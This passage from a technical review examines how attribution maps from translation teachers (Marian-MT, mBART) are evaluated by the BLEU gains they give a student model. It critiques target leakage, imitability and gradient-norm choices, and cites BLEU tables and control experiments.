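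| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 51.4 | 54.1 | 63.0 | 68.7 | 74.4 |

With Marian-MT as the teacher, the best attribution maps raised the student's BLEU by 20.0 points for German, 28.8 for French and 27.9 for Arabic. Attention and value zeroing helped most for all three languages, followed by gradient × activation. Methods that score the input embeddings helped less, and GradientSHAP always came last.

The mBART maps were less reliable for German. When the student added the map instead of multiplying by it, the gradient norm, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT changed BLEU by at most 0.2 points, and attention lowered it by 1.1. Value zeroing still raised BLEU by 17.3 points. Nourbakhsh and colleagues noticed that mBART's attention gives high values to the last source token for nearly every target token. The attention in Ferrando and Costa-jussà's model often did the same.

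After rescaling, the other source tokens have values near zero, such as 0.02 and 0.06. Adding these to the attention scores changes the ratio of the two tokens' weights by only 4 per cent. If the student has instead learned attention scores of 50 for both tokens, multiplying by these values gives 1 and 3, and the second token gets about seven times the weight of the first. This may be why multiplication improved the results for the attention maps.

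Applying the maps to only four of the eight heads made little difference, but moving them to cross-attention had a large effect. Most combinations of method and operator then lowered BLEU, and the ranking changed. For German, multiplying by the attention map gave 25.6 and multiplying by the value zeroing map gave 24.7, both below the 25.8 without a map, while gradient × activation gave 28.6 and Integrated Gradients gave 28.5. For Arabic, replacing the student's cross-attention with the teacher's lowered BLEU by 27.1 points.

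Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the fixed maps stop matching once the student's translation departs from the reference, which would explain the losses. For example, the map's fifth column describes the reference's fifth token, which may not be the word the student is about to produce. But cross-attention is also the only place where the map's rows and columns mean the same thing as those of the attention matrix, and for German and French the methods that did best in the encoder did not do best there. Value zeroing came first again only for Arabic, with 42.9 under multiplication. The ranking therefore depends on where the student receives the map as well as on how well the map describes the teacher.

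### Reproducing the teacher's own output

To come closer to measuring faithfulness, Nourbakhsh and colleagues replaced the human references with Marian-MT translations and computed the maps for those. Without a map, the student scored 54.6 BLEU for German, 53.4 for French and 59.5 for Arabic. These scores are higher than with human references, which fits the observation by Ding and colleagues that models translate more literally than people. The best maps raised the scores to 75.4, 83.0 and 82.8.

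The ranking was broadly the same as with human references, with attention and value zeroing first and GradientSHAP last. Some of the smaller differences look erratic. On French, multiplying by the gradient norm gave 73.4 and gradient × input gave 62.2, but the two were within a point of each other on German and Arabic. The tables give a single figure per configuration, so chance differences between training runs could explain gaps like this.

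The rankings may be similar because the better methods describe the teacher more accurately, whatever translation it is scoring. Or both tests may reward the maps that give the student the most usable information about the target sentence that it would not otherwise have.

### How much the maps give away

The teacher needs the complete target sentence to compute a map, and the student receives the map at test time as well as in training. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that this is an oracle setting and treat the BLEU scores only as relative measures of explanation quality. But even the relative measures are affected if some maps reveal more of the target than others.

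In one of their examples, the German sentence is "Ich dachte, dass es damit beendet wäre", and the reference is "I thought that would be the end of it". Without a map, the student wrote "I thought it was finished", a good translation that scored only 9.9 BLEU. With a map from value zeroing, it wrote "I thought this might be the end of it", which scored 58.1. Nothing in the German requires the phrase "the end of it", so the map probably steered the student towards the reference's wording.

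The encoder results support the same conclusion. An encoder's self-attention relates source tokens to each other, but the columns of the map stand for target tokens. The score linking source token 3 to target token 5 therefore appears where the student would normally relate source tokens 3 and 5. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call the resulting gains counterintuitive and suggest that this arrangement makes future information available to the whole sequence. Even with the replace operator, which discards the student's own comparisons between words, the attention map raised German BLEU from 25.8 to 40.2. That gain is hard to explain unless the map gave the student information about the target.

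Two controls, random maps and nearly diagonal ones, lowered BLEU by 2.1 to 4.2 points, so an arbitrary matrix does not help. If the control maps had the same dimensions as the real ones, these results also suggest that the length of the translation is not enough to explain the gains. But neither control contains information about which words the target uses or in what order, so they cannot show whether the real maps help by describing the teacher faithfully or by leaking information about the target.

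An earlier experiment comes closer to doing so. In *Quantifying the Overlap*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer (2025) built maps from grammar alone. A tagger labelled the words of both sentences, and each entry of the map was 1 if the source and target words had the same label and 0 otherwise. For "das Haus" and "the house", the part-of-speech map links the two articles and the two nouns. They made similar maps from grammatical roles (dependency labels) and from named-entity labels, such as those for people and places.

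For comparison, they reduced attribution maps from OPUS-MT models to zeros and ones by keeping only the highest score in each row. They multiplied each kind of map into the encoder's self-attention and trained on 200,000 sentence pairs per language pair. The BLEU scores were:

| Map | French–English | Spanish–Italian | German–English | English–Danish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 28.8 | 29.1 | 16.9 | 13.9 |
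| Gradient norm | 30.0 | 29.1 | 16.7 | 15.4 |
| Attention | 40.0 | 36.7 | 22.4 | 38.7 |
| Value zeroing | 40.0 | 38.4 | 23.7 | 26.4 |
| Part of speech | 43.5 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 21.9 |
| Dependency label | 37.7 | 38.2 | 15.1 | 13.8 |
| Named entity | 27.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 11.6 |

The part-of-speech maps beat every attribution method for French–English and Spanish–Italian. They cannot be faithful to the translation model, because the tagger produced its labels without using the translation model. Each column marks the source words that share a label with one target word, so the maps give information about the grammar of the reference translation. Maps can therefore produce a large gain in BLEU without containing any information about the model under study, which seriously weakens the argument that the maps with the largest gains are the most faithful.

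Nourbakhsh and colleagues also measured overlap by recall, the percentage of a tag map's links that an attribution map includes. For part of speech, recall was 27 to 41 per cent for attention, 25 to 32 for the gradient norm and 15 to 25 for value zeroing. The gradient norm included more of the part-of-speech links than value zeroing did but helped the student much less. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that its remaining links add noise. The difference must lie in which words those links connect rather than in how many there are, because every attribution map has one link per row, so a map with more matching links has fewer of the others.

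Attention and value zeroing shared 57 to 67 per cent of their links, while attention and the gradient norm shared 22 to 25 per cent. For named entities, recall was below 3 per cent for every method, and the named-entity maps did not help in any language pair. Multiplying by a map that is almost entirely zero sets most of the student's own attention scores to zero.

A cleaner version of the test would show the student the maps during training but not at test time, so the maps could not reveal the test translations. In the 2025 paper, Nourbakhsh and colleagues propose this as future work because it would make the method more practical.

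### Maps that are easy to imitate

Even without a leak, attention maps could have an advantage because the student uses them inside its own attention mechanism. To examine this, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) trained another network, the Attributor, to predict a teacher's map from the source and target sentences. The Attributor has three encoder and three decoder layers, and its predicted map is a weighted combination of cross-attention scores passed through a softmax.

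For each target token, the three highest-scoring source tokens in the real map were compared with the three highest in the predicted map. A method's average overlap correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with the student's BLEU when it was given that method's maps. A measure of whether the top three were in the same order correlated with BLEU at 0.74 to 0.95. Kullback–Leibler divergence over the whole map predicted BLEU poorly, partly because value zeroing had a very high divergence but still gave large gains.

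Each of these correlations is calculated across eight methods, so attention and value zeroing, whose BLEU scores are far from the rest, can account for much of their strength. Nourbakhsh and colleagues take the correlations to mean that a student benefits from maps that a Transformer can imitate. If so, the test measures a property of the student at least as much as a property of the explanation. A faithful map with an irregular pattern would be hard to imitate and could rank low. Maps that are easy to imitate do not always help the student either. The Attributor reproduced mBART's attention best of all, largely because the last source token always scored highest, but those maps lowered German BLEU under three of the four operators.

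### What the test leaves out about gradients

The results provide little evidence about signed scores, because Nourbakhsh and colleagues reduced every gradient-based vector to its L2 norm, which has no sign. The norm did better than averaging the vector's entries. "Gradient × input" here therefore means the norm of the entry-by-entry product, which explains why it came within 0.8 points of the gradient norm in every column of the main table. Taking the norm also removes the completeness of Integrated Gradients, because the norms do not add up to the change in output.

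The eight methods did not include SmoothGrad. GradientSHAP, the most similar method tested, ranked last, but this is weak evidence against averaging over noise. With Captum's default settings, GradientSHAP adds no noise and amounts to a rough estimate of Integrated Gradients. Nourbakhsh and colleagues do not report using other settings.

The maps also cover only the source, so the test cannot penalise a method for missing the prefix's influence. Inseq can score the prefix too, but Nourbakhsh and colleagues left that for future work. The older surrogate test did give the second model words from both inputs.

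### Gradients at the encoder's last layer

Gradient × activation at the encoder's last layer beat every method that scores the input embeddings, for both teachers and all three language pairs. A possible reason is that it linearises less of the model. Let hⱼ be the encoder's output vector at position j, and p the probability of the target word. By the chain rule, the gradient for the source embedding xᵢ is

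∂p/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ)ᵀ ∂p/∂hⱼ

Gradient × activation uses only the last factor, which depends on how the decoder responds to the encoder's output. A score at the embeddings also uses the first factor, a linear approximation of the whole encoder. Leaving out the encoder shortens the path from 12 layers to 6 in Marian-MT and from 24 to 12 in mBART, and it removes a source of error if the encoder is highly non-linear.

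If this hypothesis is right, the advantage should be larger for the deeper model. With multiplication, gradient × activation beat gradient × input by 4.0 points for German, 4.5 for French and 3.4 for Arabic when Marian-MT was the teacher, and by 4.0, 5.4 and 5.8 when mBART was. These figures are consistent with the hypothesis, but they are weak evidence because the two teachers differ in much more than depth. Nourbakhsh and colleagues similarly suggest that mBART's gradient maps are more diffuse because gradients become less sharp as they pass back through a deep network.

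An alternative explanation is that scores for the encoder's output vectors may look more like attention maps, which the student uses well, because the decoder's cross-attention reads those vectors directly. The scores also belong to positions rather than words. Ferrando and colleagues found that much of each final encoder vector comes from other positions, so a high score at "Kollegen" may partly reflect "liebe" or "Herr", and the student test cannot penalise this.

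An analyst could test the linearisation hypothesis without a student by shrinking one source embedding towards zero in small steps and comparing the change in p with what the gradient predicts. The analyst would then repeat the procedure with the encoder's output vector at the same position. If non-linearity in the encoder is the problem, the prediction should fail sooner for the embedding than for the output vector.
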